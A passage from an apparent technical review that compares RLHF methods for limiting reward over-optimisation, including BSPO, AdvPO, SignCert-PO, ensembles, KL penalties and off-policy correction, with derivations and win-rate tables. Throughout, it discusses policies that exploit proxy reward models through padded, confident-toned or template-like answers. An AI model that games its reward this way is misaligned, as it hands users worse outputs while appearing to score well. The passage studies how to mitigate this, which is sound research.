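| U deducted from each response separately | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67.0 | 30.0 |

Much of AdvPO's improvement on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. AdvPO beat a version of itself without them as clearly as it beat PPO, but its lead over PPO with reference responses was much smaller. That smaller lead came from 94 decided comparisons, and chance alone would produce a lead of that size about one time in ten.

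### Staying close to the wording of the training responses

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure coverage in the text itself. Their method, BSPO, predicts how likely each token is to come next in a response like those in the preference data. A token counts as supported if this probability is above a threshold, 0.0001 in the main experiments. A response with any unsupported token counts as unsupported.

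To test whether this distinction matters, they collected the responses a policy generated during PPO training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on its test set, but on only 58% to 62% of the pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

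BSPO discourages unsupported tokens through PPO's value network, which predicts from the text so far how well the finished response will score. The network normally learns each prediction from the one it makes a token later, but after an unsupported token, BSPO replaces that target with a fixed value of −15, which is below any score the reward model gives.

Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens. It picks a common token 90% of the time, which leads to an expected score of 1, and an unsupported token 10% of the time, which leads to a response that the reward model overrates at 6. The average is 1.5, so ordinary training gives the common token an advantage of −0.5 and the unsupported one +4.5. If the unsupported token counts as −15 instead, the average falls to −0.6 and the advantages become +1.6 and −14.4, so the policy learns to avoid the unsupported token.

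Once the policy has stopped using such tokens, the values of all the others are the same as in ordinary training. A KL penalty, by contrast, applies to every departure from the reference policy, including those that the reward model can score accurately. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, each update improves the policy until it reaches the one that the reward model scores highest among those using only supported tokens. The proof therefore assumes that the reward model's scores are right wherever the data provides support.

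Ono and colleagues classify BSPO as a change to the reward model's training, and this is correct for BSPO as Dai and colleagues built it. They keep the language model's original output layer next to the reward head and train both together, with

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.01 × next-token loss on the responses in the preference data.

The two outputs share every other layer, so the second term changes the features and therefore the scores, though the effect on accuracy was small. The policy update needs only a reward model and an estimate of the token probabilities. A developer could leave a finished reward model unchanged and train a separate language model on the responses in the preference data, which would not require the labels. BSPO would then occupy the same middle position as AdvPO. The comparison with other methods supports this reading. Dai and colleagues trained every policy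 against the same jointly trained reward models, so BSPO's lead came from the changed value update.

In their gold-model experiments, the policy had 7 billion parameters and the proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion. With BSPO, the gold score rose throughout training at all three proxy sizes, while most of the other methods, including a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble, showed overoptimisation. The number of unsupported tokens per response climbed sharply in the runs that collapsed and stayed low with BSPO. BSPO still worked at KL divergences where policies constrained only by a KL penalty had begun to decline. In another test, the reward model was trained on the original preference data and GPT-4o judged the answers. Between the halfway point and the end of training, PPO's win rate against the initial model fell from 51% to 47%, while BSPO's rose from 58% to 62%.

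Thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well, but progress was slower with a threshold ten times higher or lower than that range. The method depends on a value network, which GRPO does not have.

A more basic limitation is that a supported response can still have an incorrect score. In the earlier example, the preference data contains both A and B answers, so BSPO would allow the policy to switch entirely to A answers. Rejected responses count towards support as much as preferred ones. A response can also be unlike anything in the data even though each token is a plausible continuation, for example when an answer goes on too long. BSPO gives some protection against this, since in practice it kept answers to a moderate length while PPO's approached the maximum. Dai and colleagues add that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

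### How easily an advantage changes sign

AdvPO and BSPO need the responses the reward model was trained on. Ono and colleagues designed SignCert-PO for developers who do not have them. For each completion, it calculates the smallest change to the reward head that would flip the sign of the completion's advantage, and it reduces the weight of completions for which that change is small.

The calculation is short. Let h be the features of one completion and h̄ the average features of the group of completions for the same prompt. The constant in the score cancels when the group's mean score is subtracted, so the advantage is

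A = w · (h − h̄).

If the head changes from w to w + d, the advantage changes by d · (h − h̄). For a change of a given length ‖d‖, this is largest when d points along h − h̄ or directly against it, and its size is then ‖d‖ · ‖h − h̄‖. The advantage reaches zero when this equals |A|. The shortest change that can do so has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Ono and colleagues call Δ the certified sign-preservation radius, since no change to the head shorter than Δ can reverse the sign. They then suppose that the head could be wrong by any change up to a length ε, and replace each advantage by its least favourable value. For a positive advantage this is A − ε‖h − h̄‖, and for a negative one it is A + ε‖h − h̄‖. Both equal

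(1 − ε/Δ) · A,

so the method multiplies each advantage by the weight 1 − ε/Δ.

Since A is the product of ‖w‖, ‖h − h̄‖ and the cosine of the angle between w and h − h̄, the radius Δ equals ‖w‖ times the absolute value of that cosine. It is large when a completion differs from the group average mainly along w, the direction that changes the reward most, and small when it differs mainly in directions that barely affect the reward. Moving a completion farther from the average in the same direction doesn't change its radius.

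At each update, the method calculates the radius Δ for every completion in the batch and sets ε to a chosen quantile of these radii, such as the 40th percentile. The 40% of completions with radii below ε then have negative weights, because ε/Δ is greater than 1. Ono and colleagues neither cut these weights off at zero nor rescale them, so the update pushes these completions in the opposite direction to the one the reward model indicates. The share of completions with negative weights is the same in every batch, however accurate the reward model is.

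For example, suppose four completions in a group each have two features, and the group's average features are (0, 0). The reward head is (1, 0.4) and ε = 0.5.

| Completion | Features | Advantage | Radius Δ | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.3 |
| 4 | (0, −3) | −1.2 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.3 |

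Completion 3 has the highest score because it has a large amount of a feature to which the head gives little weight. If that weight were −0.1 instead of 0.4, a change of exactly 0.5, the completion's advantage would be −0.3. The advantages of completions 1 and 2 keep their signs but are halved.

### Why a single worst case does not separate the completions

Robust optimisation usually considers a single worst case for all completions together, as AdvPO does. Ono and colleagues prove that, when the uncertainty set is a sphere around the reward model's head, this is equivalent to subtracting ε times the length of the policy's average feature vector from the objective. The resulting correction to the policy gradient uses one direction for the whole batch and doesn't account for how reliable each completion's advantage is.

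Strictly speaking, the completions can lose different numbers of points, because the worst case replaces w with one adjusted head, which changes each completion's score according to its features. The adjustment, however, depends only on the average features. Adding (1, 0) to the features of all four completions in the example leaves the advantages and the weights in the table unchanged, since both depend only on differences from the group average. But the average is now (1, 0), so the single worst head is (1, 0.4) − 0.5 · (1, 0) = (0.5, 0.4). Under this head the four advantages are 0.5, −0.5, 1.2 and −1.2. The correction halves the two advantages that were hard to reverse and leaves the two fragile ones unchanged.

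Taking the worst case of the summed advantages across heads would not help either, because the advantages within a group add up to zero for every head.

SignCert-PO avoids both problems by allowing a different worst head for each completion, though this makes the advantages somewhat less consistent with one another. In the table, the new advantages of completions 1 and 2 come from a head of (0.5, 0.4), and those of completions 3 and 4 from a head of (1, −0.1). The only head that would produce all four is (0.5, −0.1), which is 0.71 away from the original and so outside the set. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their version is more conservative than one with a shared worst head, which they leave for future work.

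### When the weight turns negative

The reversal is the least intuitive part of the method. In the example, training makes completion 3 less likely although the reward model scores it highest, and completion 4 more likely although it scores lowest. Both changes are right if the second feature is an exploit, but if it is a real merit that the head correctly gives a modest weight, the update suppresses the best answer and promotes the worst. The increase for completion 4 is especially hard to describe as caution, because the only evidence about that completion is unfavourable.

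Uncertainty alone does not justify a negative weight. A negative weight means that some head within the uncertainty set would reverse the advantage's sign, not that the reversed sign is more probable. Ono and colleagues also consider a probabilistic version, in which the plausible heads follow a normal distribution centred on the trained one. The average advantage over these heads equals the original advantage, and the probability of a wrong sign is never more than one half. On that view, a doubtful completion's influence on the update should be reduced but not reversed.

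Reversal can sometimes help. In the earlier example of four summaries, padded summary C's inflated score gave A, B, C and D advantages of 0.9, −0.1, 0.8 and −1.6, when B's should have been +0.25. Suppose all four summaries are equally far from the group average in features, so the method moves each advantage by the same amount, say 0.3, towards zero and past it if necessary. The results are 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and −1.3. B's advantage is now close to its correct value, but C, the source of the error, keeps most of its undeserved boost.

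The same shift would wrongly reverse both B and C if it were applied to the correct scores, whose advantages are 1.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −1.25. The rule also jumps abruptly at the group mean, where advantages of +0.01 and −0.01 become −0.29 and +0.29. Ono and colleagues don't report a run with the negative weights set to zero, which would show how much of the method's benefit depends on reversal.

Their tests suggest that the choice of quantile may matter. With a policy of 1 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, the win rate was 21% without reweighting and 20% when a tenth of the completions had negative weights. It rose to 60% when 40% of them did, and fell to 53% when half did. With a policy of 1.5 billion parameters from another model family, reweighting gave no gain at any setting. As the share of completions with negative weights rose from a tenth to a half, that policy's win rate fell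 from 66% to 54%, even though the proxy reward model's accuracy on its completions rose from 67% to 72%. A policy can therefore produce completions that the reward model judges more accurately and still write worse summaries, presumably because it has learned less.

### Checks on the radius

The derivation considers errors only in the reward model's head, although the other parameters could be wrong too. Ono and colleagues define a radius for changes to all the parameters, but calculating it requires a separate gradient for each completion, and their attempts soon ran out of memory. They prove that, to a first approximation, the head's radius is never smaller than the radius for all the parameters. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover changes elsewhere in the network, where a change smaller than the head's radius might reverse the sign.

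The method depends on the head's radius putting completions in roughly the right order. A test on eight completions for each of 500 Reddit posts added random noise to the reward model ten times and recorded how often each completion's advantage kept its sign. The rank correlation between the radius and this rate was 0.72 when the noise affected all the parameters, and 0.67 when it affected the numerical representation of the input text. The first correlation remained stable as the policy trained. The sign of the advantage also matched the gold model's more often for completions with a larger radius.

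These correlations are less surprising than they may look, because an advantage near zero changes sign easily under almost any disturbance. Any measure that grows with the size of the advantage should therefore do fairly well, but Ono and colleagues do not report the same correlations for the size of the advantage alone.

They did examine which part of the formula affects the weights most. A small radius can come from a small advantage or from features far from the group average. They had suggested that exploits, such as wordy or template-like answers that score highly, often fall into the second case. When they divided a trained policy's completions into ten groups by weight, the size of the advantage varied strongly between groups, while the feature distance was nearly constant. The completions with the lowest weights were mostly ones the reward model scored near the average, not unusual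 ones with high scores.

A second experiment removed the features from the formula and based the weights only on the size of the advantage. The win rate was 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for ordinary training, so about 33 of the 39 points of improvement came from shrinking or reversing small advantages. Although the paper does not mention it, a developer can calculate these weights using only the reward model's scores, not its parameters or features. Because ε is a quantile, the length of the head cancels, and each completion's weight becomes 1 − q/|A|, where |A| is the size of its advantage and q is a quantile of |A| across the batch.

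### Sensitive scores and wrong scores

The radius measures how sensitive a sign is to changes in the head, not how likely the sign is to be wrong. Suppose labellers consistently preferred confident answers, so the head strongly rewards a confident tone. A completion that differs from its group mainly in tone lies close to the direction of w, so it has nearly the largest possible radius and keeps its weight. The same is true of any bias that forms a large part of what the head rewards. The radius does not shrink as the policy learns to write completions that lie further along w.

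Ono and colleagues illustrate their method, SignCert-PO, with a small artificial problem that has eight possible responses. Six have only features that the proxy and the true reward both weight at 1.0. The other two, the exploits, have only features that the proxy weights at 0.4 and the true reward at −0.1. Ordinary training settles on the exploits, while SignCert-PO suppresses them. The example shows that the method works when exploits rely on features with small proxy weights, but it does not show how often real exploits do.

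The preference data could help to tell the two situations apart. In the probabilistic version, a matrix H built from the differences within training pairs replaces the assumption that all directions are equally uncertain, and the radius becomes

|A| / √( (h − h̄)ᵀ H⁻¹ (h − h̄) ).

Suppose the training pairs in the example differed mostly in the second feature, so that H had 1 and 100 on its diagonal. The radius of completions 1 and 2 would still be 1, but that of completions 3 and 4 would rise from 0.4 to 4. The completions whose signs SignCert-PO reverses would then have the most reliable advantages.

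Even with the data, every version of the radius assumes that the features are sound. If the network represents a padded answer and an informative one by the same features, no change to the head can separate them. The radius also does not cover errors in the size of a score, as the padded summary shows, and Ono and colleagues name this as a limitation. Reweighting does not replace a KL penalty either. When β was reduced to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

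SignCert-PO also needs a reward model with a linear head and features that the developer can access. This rules out services that return only a score and language-model judges that write out a verdict. The formula is exact for Dr.GRPO, and a similar formula is exact for simpler algorithms whose baseline does not depend on the reward head. Ono and colleagues offer only approximations for PPO and for the original GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of the group's scores.

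## Costs, direct comparisons and combinations

SignCert-PO adds almost no running time, but the developer must be able to read the reward model's features. Other methods need preference data, more reward models or new labels. The table lists what each method adds to plain policy optimisation against one finished reward model. The running times for AdvPO and BSPO come from experiments by Ono and colleagues with policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

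| Method | New labels | Access needed | Extra training | Extra memory and time in policy optimisation | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None | Scores | None | A copy of the reference policy, which also processes each completion | β |
| Reference resets | None | Scores | None | As for the KL penalty | β, length of stages |
| Gradient regularisation | None | Scores | None | A second gradient per update, about 1% more time in one test | γ, ε |
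| Reshaped scores (PAR) | None | Scores | None | At least one scored reference response per prompt | β |
| SignCert-PO | None | Reward head and features | None | Negligible | β, share of completions with negative weights |
| AdvPO | None | Features, preference data, reference responses | One pass over the preference data | One matrix, 45% to 53% more time | Size of the uncertainty set |
| BSPO | None | Preference data | A next-token output, trained with the reward model | 25% to 32% more time | Token threshold |
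| Changed loss or generated pairs | Usually none from people | Preference data | One reward model | None | Weight of each added term |
| Ensemble of m models | None | Preference data, or m finished models | Up to m − 1 more reward models | m − 1 more models to store and run | Combining rule, λ |
| Off-policy correction | None | Preference data and the original model's probabilities | One reward model per later stage | About a fifth more time per run | Length of stages, cap and flattening of weights |
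| New comparisons in rounds | Often thousands | Earlier comparisons, if reused | One reward model per round | None per step | Number and size of rounds |

A developer who changes the loss or adds generated pairs does that work once, and every policy later trained against that reward model benefits. With a post-hoc method, the developer has to choose settings again whenever the policy or the reward model changes.

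Memory is the main obstacle to ensembles. Zhang and colleagues point out that holding several reward models in memory may force a developer to make each one smaller, which tends to make them less accurate. AdvPO avoids this problem. For a reward model with 2,048 features, AdvPO's matrix contains about 4.2 million numbers and takes up about 17 megabytes. Calculating one response's uncertainty takes about 4.2 million multiplications, far fewer than running the reward model, so the extra time that Ono and colleagues measured must come mostly from other parts of the procedure or from their implementation.

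Reports differ on how much overhead BSPO adds. Dai and colleagues call its extra memory and computing negligible, but they compare it with PPO, which already trains a value network. The slowdown in the table is relative to Dr.GRPO, which has no value network, and this may explain part of the difference.

### Using someone else's reward model

A downloaded reward model often comes without its preference data. Without that data, a developer cannot use AdvPO, BSPO as published, off-policy correction or any method that retrains on the original comparisons. The developer can still use an ensemble if several suitable reward models are public. The publisher could make AdvPO possible by releasing the 17-megabyte matrix, without releasing the responses used to compute it.

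If an online interface returns only scores, developers also cannot use SignCert-PO or correct the features or the reward head. They can still use KL penalties, resets, gradient regularisation, score reshaping and the variant of SignCert-PO based only on the size of each advantage. That variant did better than AdvPO and BSPO on summaries with the smallest policy. But each score may cost money, and a run of 2,000 updates with 256 completions each requires 512,000 scores. Testing another setting requires another run.

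Research papers give only indirect evidence of what developers do. In their work on gradient regularisation, Ackermann and colleagues call the KL penalty the most common protection for trained reward models and say that updating the reward with new data can be costly. Ono and colleagues mention that many pipelines use third-party reward models. The developers who dropped the KL penalty in 2025 did so for rule-based rewards, which involve no learned reward model to retrain. None of this shows how often large developers retrain their reward models while a policy is training.

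### Five methods on the same tasks

The broadest direct comparison comes from Ono and colleagues. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies to summarise Reddit posts, and Qwen2.5 policies to follow the general instructions in AlpacaFarm. Each proxy reward model was the same size as its policy, except in the ensemble, which used three smaller models and subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Pythia policies trained for 2,000 steps and Qwen policies for 500, with eight completions per prompt. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. Figures with ± are means and standard deviations over three seeds, and the others are from single runs.

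| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 ± 0.2 | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 25.2 ± 0.4 | 35.6 ± 0.4 | 37.8 ± 0.7 | 47.9 ± 0.6 |
| Plain Dr.GRPO | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 42.3 ± 4.0 |
| Three-model ensemble | 6.1 ± 3.6 | 59.6 ± 5.3 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
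| BSPO | 40.4 ± 1.2 | 78.3 ± 0.7 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 ± 2.6 | 58.1 ± 1.0 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 ± 7.0 | 48.6 ± 0.9 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 66.0 ± 1.9 | 72.0 ± 4.2 | 91.2 ± 0.8 | 48.6 ± 2.1 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

Plain Dr.GRPO, the ensemble and SignCert-PO each took about 7.5 seconds per step on eight GPUs with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, while BSPO took 9.9 and AdvPO 10.9. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the first three took 10.7 to 10.8 seconds, BSPO 13.4 and AdvPO 16.3. The ensemble took about as long as plain Dr.GRPO because its three members together were about as large as the single reward model.

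SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six columns, but its lead is clear in only two: summaries with Pythia 1B and instructions with Qwen 1.5B. In the three columns for larger policies, it leads AdvPO by 1.2 to 2.9 points, similar to the variation between seeds, and two of the three AdvPO figures come from single runs. On summaries with Qwen 1.5B, BSPO leads by 12 points and SignCert-PO does no better than plain optimisation. A single run with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy gave 89.0% for SignCert-PO and 87.3% for plain optimisation.

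On instruction following, plain optimisation made both Qwen policies worse than they were before reinforcement learning. SignCert-PO avoided this decline, but with the 3-billion-parameter policy it gained only 3 points over the starting model, less than the standard deviation of its score.

The researchers wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code. This matters most for BSPO. Their version did much worse than plain optimisation on summaries with the two larger policies, whereas Dai and colleagues found that BSPO outperformed its competitors with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The implementation may not be the cause, because the two studies also differ in task, data and optimisation algorithm.

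Even an ensemble of three 1-billion-parameter reward models reached only 5.9% with Pythia 1B, so the small size of the ensemble's members does not fully explain its poor results on summaries. The ensemble may have had too few members, since Coste and colleagues found four noticeably better than three.

For Pythia 1B, the methods rank in the same order when Google's Gemma-3-27B replaces the original gold model as judge, although every win rate is lower. Gemma is unrelated to the gold models, the policies and the proxies. Under its judging, the win rates were 43.7% for SignCert-PO, 25.1% for AdvPO, 21.9% for BSPO, 13.3% for plain optimisation and 3.5% for the ensemble.

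### Early stopping and a better KL penalty

On summaries with Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO scored 60.0% and plain optimisation 21.0%. This lead depends largely on when the researchers measured the policies, because plain optimisation first improved the policy and then made it much worse. The table compares results at the end of training with the best results during training, and includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model.

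| Method | End of training | Best point |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| Plain Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 55.8 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 62.1 |

The gap between the two reinforcement-learning methods is 6 points when each is at its best, instead of 39. The best plain policy also beats the final AdvPO, BSPO and ensemble policies on this task, although the paper does not report those methods' best results. DPO's final policy beats all three as well, so DPO may interest a developer who already has the preference data.

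Stopping at the best checkpoint requires some measure of true quality during training. Human judges need 400 comparisons to estimate a win rate to within about 5 points, so checking ten checkpoints would take 4,000 comparisons and could still miss the peak by a few points. Timing matters less with SignCert-PO, which lost only 2 points between its peak and the end of training.

A suitable KL penalty could provide some of the same stability as SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty's weight, β, on Pythia summaries. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with and without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO gave a higher win rate and a higher gold reward than plain optimisation. Stronger penalties kept the plain policy closer to its starting point, but it did not match SignCert-PO's peak gold reward at any β they tried.

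However, an earlier study suggests that a better-tuned baseline could do much better. In their work on off-policy correction, Johannes Ackermann and colleagues trained a Pythia policy of the same size on the same task with the same gold model, using ordinary PPO and a fixed reward model. It reached 62.9%, slightly above SignCert-PO. Their KL coefficient was 0.05, while the later study included no values between 0.01 and 0.1. The algorithms, training lengths and implementations also differed, so the coefficient may not explain the whole gap. Ackermann worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the task is a less likely explanation.

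In their work on gradient regularisation, Ackermann and colleagues obtained a similar result, 62.2%, with a fixed reference policy, and raised it to 78.1% with reference resets. The comparison of the five methods doesn't include resets, although resets need only the reward model's scores.

### More preference data

Ono and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, so we can compare improving the reward model with protecting the policy from it. Their standard summarisation dataset has one pair of responses for each of 116,000 prompts. They generated up to 20 pairs per prompt, 2.3 million in total, and trained new proxy reward models on them. The SignCert-PO columns give the lowest and highest win rates across six settings, with 10% to 50% of completions receiving negative weights. Only the results in the first row come from several seeds.

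| Pairs per prompt | Pythia 1B, plain | Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO | Qwen 1.5B, plain | Qwen 1.5B, SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 20.3 to 60.0 | 66.9 | 53.6 to 66.0 |
| 5 | 63.3 | 49.6 to 68.0 | 94.5 | 90.4 to 95.9 |
| 10 | 55.3 | 66.8 to 77.9 | 94.3 | 90.4 to 95.7 |
| 20 | 64.1 | 43.0 to 56.1 | 95.3 | 94.3 to 96.9 |

With five pairs per prompt, plain optimisation of the Pythia policy did slightly better than SignCert-PO did with one. For the Qwen policy, the extra data raised the win rate by 28 points, while SignCert-PO gave no improvement on the original data. But the gold model labelled these pairs. A developer using human labellers would have to pay for about 464,000 more comparisons, whereas SignCert-PO requires none for training.

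The two approaches worked well together at 10 pairs per prompt, where SignCert-PO improved the Pythia policy at every setting, by up to 23 points. At 20 pairs, SignCert-PO made the policy worse at every setting, by 8 to 21 points. The researchers attribute the decline with the largest datasets to overfitting of the reward model, but that does not explain why plain optimisation had its best result, 64.1%, with the same amount of data.

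The proxy's accuracy does not explain the low win rates either. At 20 pairs per prompt, the proxy's average accuracy during training was 59.8% with plain optimisation and 69.2% with SignCert-PO at the 40% setting, yet the SignCert-PO policy had the lowest win rate in the row. One unlucky policy run would not produce six low results, but the six runs probably share one reward model, so a peculiarity of that model could affect them all. More seeds are needed to tell whether SignCert-PO harms policies when the reward model is trained on many pairs per prompt.

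### Choosing settings without a gold model

For every method, Ono and colleagues chose the settings with the highest gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, the same measure they reported. This makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. They tried six KL coefficients for plain optimisation of the two smaller policies, six quantiles for SignCert-PO, four uncertainty budgets for AdvPO and three thresholds for BSPO, so some methods had more chances at a lucky result. They did not vary the KL coefficient for the larger policies.

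The settings for SignCert-PO did not transfer well between policies. With one pair per prompt, Pythia 1B did best with 40% negative weights, but that share left Qwen 1.5B about 7 points below plain optimisation. Qwen did best with 10%, which did not improve Pythia's results. A share of 30% is a reasonable compromise, with results of 49.8% for Pythia and 63.7% for Qwen, but a developer could not know this in advance.

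Tuning a post-hoc method with human judges could take thousands of labels. Distinguishing win rates of 58% and 62% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,200 comparisons per policy, or about 7,200 for six settings. Wolf and colleagues used comparisons for only 1,000 instructions in each round of reward-model retraining, though with much smaller models. A developer who can collect enough labels to tune this carefully could consider using some of them to improve the reward model.

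### Comparisons from other studies

Ensembles did better than plain optimisation on instructions in both the five-method comparison and a study by Dai and colleagues. The two studies conflict only if the ensembles' failure on summaries is treated as a general result. Dai and colleagues trained policies on general instructions against reward models built from an existing preference dataset, and used GPT-4o as the judge. At the end of training, the policy trained with the lowest score from an ensemble won 54% of comparisons against the plain PPO policy, and BSPO won 57% against the ensemble policy.

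Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with two kinds of ensemble, with GPT-4 and humans as judges. One ensemble had three separately trained reward models of 3 billion parameters, and the other had five LoRA adapters. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first method won and lost; the rest were ties. "Separate deductions" means subtracting AdvPO's uncertainty estimate from each response's score, much as the ensemble subtracts a measure of disagreement.

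| Comparison | Dialogue, won | Dialogue, lost | Summaries, won | Summaries, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against three models | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77.0 | 20.0 |
| AdvPO against five adapters | 65.5 | 19.0 | 84.0 | 16.0 |
| Separate deductions against three models | 39.5 | 31.0 | 64.0 | 26.0 |

The last row shows that AdvPO's robust objective was not necessary to beat the three-model ensemble. AdvPO and the separate deductions used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, while each ensemble member had 3 billion, so the ensemble may have lost because its scores were less accurate or because its uncertainty estimate was worse. Zhang and colleagues also examined three 7-billion-parameter reward models, but they only measured how closely the models' disagreement tracked the error in the proxy reward and did not train a policy on the combined scores.

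Retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses does not help if the labels add new errors. Reward learning on policy, an earlier method tested in the experiments on off-policy correction, samples new responses from the policy, gives them synthetic preference labels and retrains the reward model on them. In an implementation by Ackermann and colleagues, it reached 57.1% on Pythia summaries (with a standard deviation of 9.7 points), compared with 62.9% for plain PPO and 73.6% for three stages of off-policy correction. With Qwen 1.5B, it fell below plain PPO on both summaries and chat.

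Frequent retraining was also unnecessary. Off-policy correction worked better with the reward model retrained every 100,000 completions than every 25,000 or 50,000. The researchers suspect that PPO's value network, which they restart with each new reward model, needs time to become accurate. Restarting that network without changing the reward model or the KL reference barely raised the win rate, from 59.6% for PPO to 60.0%.

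In most of these studies, the researchers' own method won. This is also true of PAR, which changes only the scores and beat WARM's averaged reward models by 10 points in experiments by Fu, Zhao and colleagues. BSPO's win on Qwen summaries is an exception, since the researchers who reported it were proposing SignCert-PO and had reason to give their own method careful attention.

### Combining the two kinds

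SignCert-PO changes the policy updates, and off-policy correction retrains the reward model, so a developer can use both. Ono and colleagues tried the combination on summaries with Pythia 1B, retraining the reward model every 100,000 samples in a run of 300,000. The table shows the win rates in per cent. Both results with off-policy correction come from a single seed.

| Policy update | Fixed reward model | Off-policy correction |
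|---|---|---|
| Plain Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 57.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 62.3 |

Off-policy correction alone adds 36.6 points to the plain result, SignCert-PO alone adds 39.0, and the two together add 41.3. If the separate gains added up, the total would be 75.6 points. Most of the benefit therefore overlaps, probably because both methods prevent the plain policy's late collapse.

If the comparison instead starts from the plain policy's best point, 55.8%, off-policy correction adds 1.8 points, SignCert-PO adds 4.2 and the combination adds 6.5, slightly more than the sum of the two. Each method may therefore also make a small improvement of its own, but the differences are too small to rely on. SignCert-PO used alone has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the combined result comes from one run.

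Training length adds to the uncertainty. The runs without off-policy correction lasted 2,000 steps, or about 512,000 completions if the listed batch size counts completions, so they may have had more time to collapse than the runs with correction. A policy of this size can also exceed a 62% win rate, since the other two studies reported 73.6% and 78.1%.

Combining SignCert-PO with reference resets would be cheaper and would leave the reward model unchanged. In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, moving the KL reference alone achieved most of off-policy correction's gain over ordinary PPO. If resets helped SignCert-PO by a similar amount, a developer without preference data could get much of the combined benefit. The published combination experiment does not test this.

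Other combinations pair a better reward model with a limit on how far the policy moves. Dai and colleagues say that BSPO is compatible with improvements to reward-model training. Coste and colleagues' ensembles worked best with a small KL penalty, and Tamber and colleagues' adversarially trained reward models led to better policies at both penalty strengths tested.
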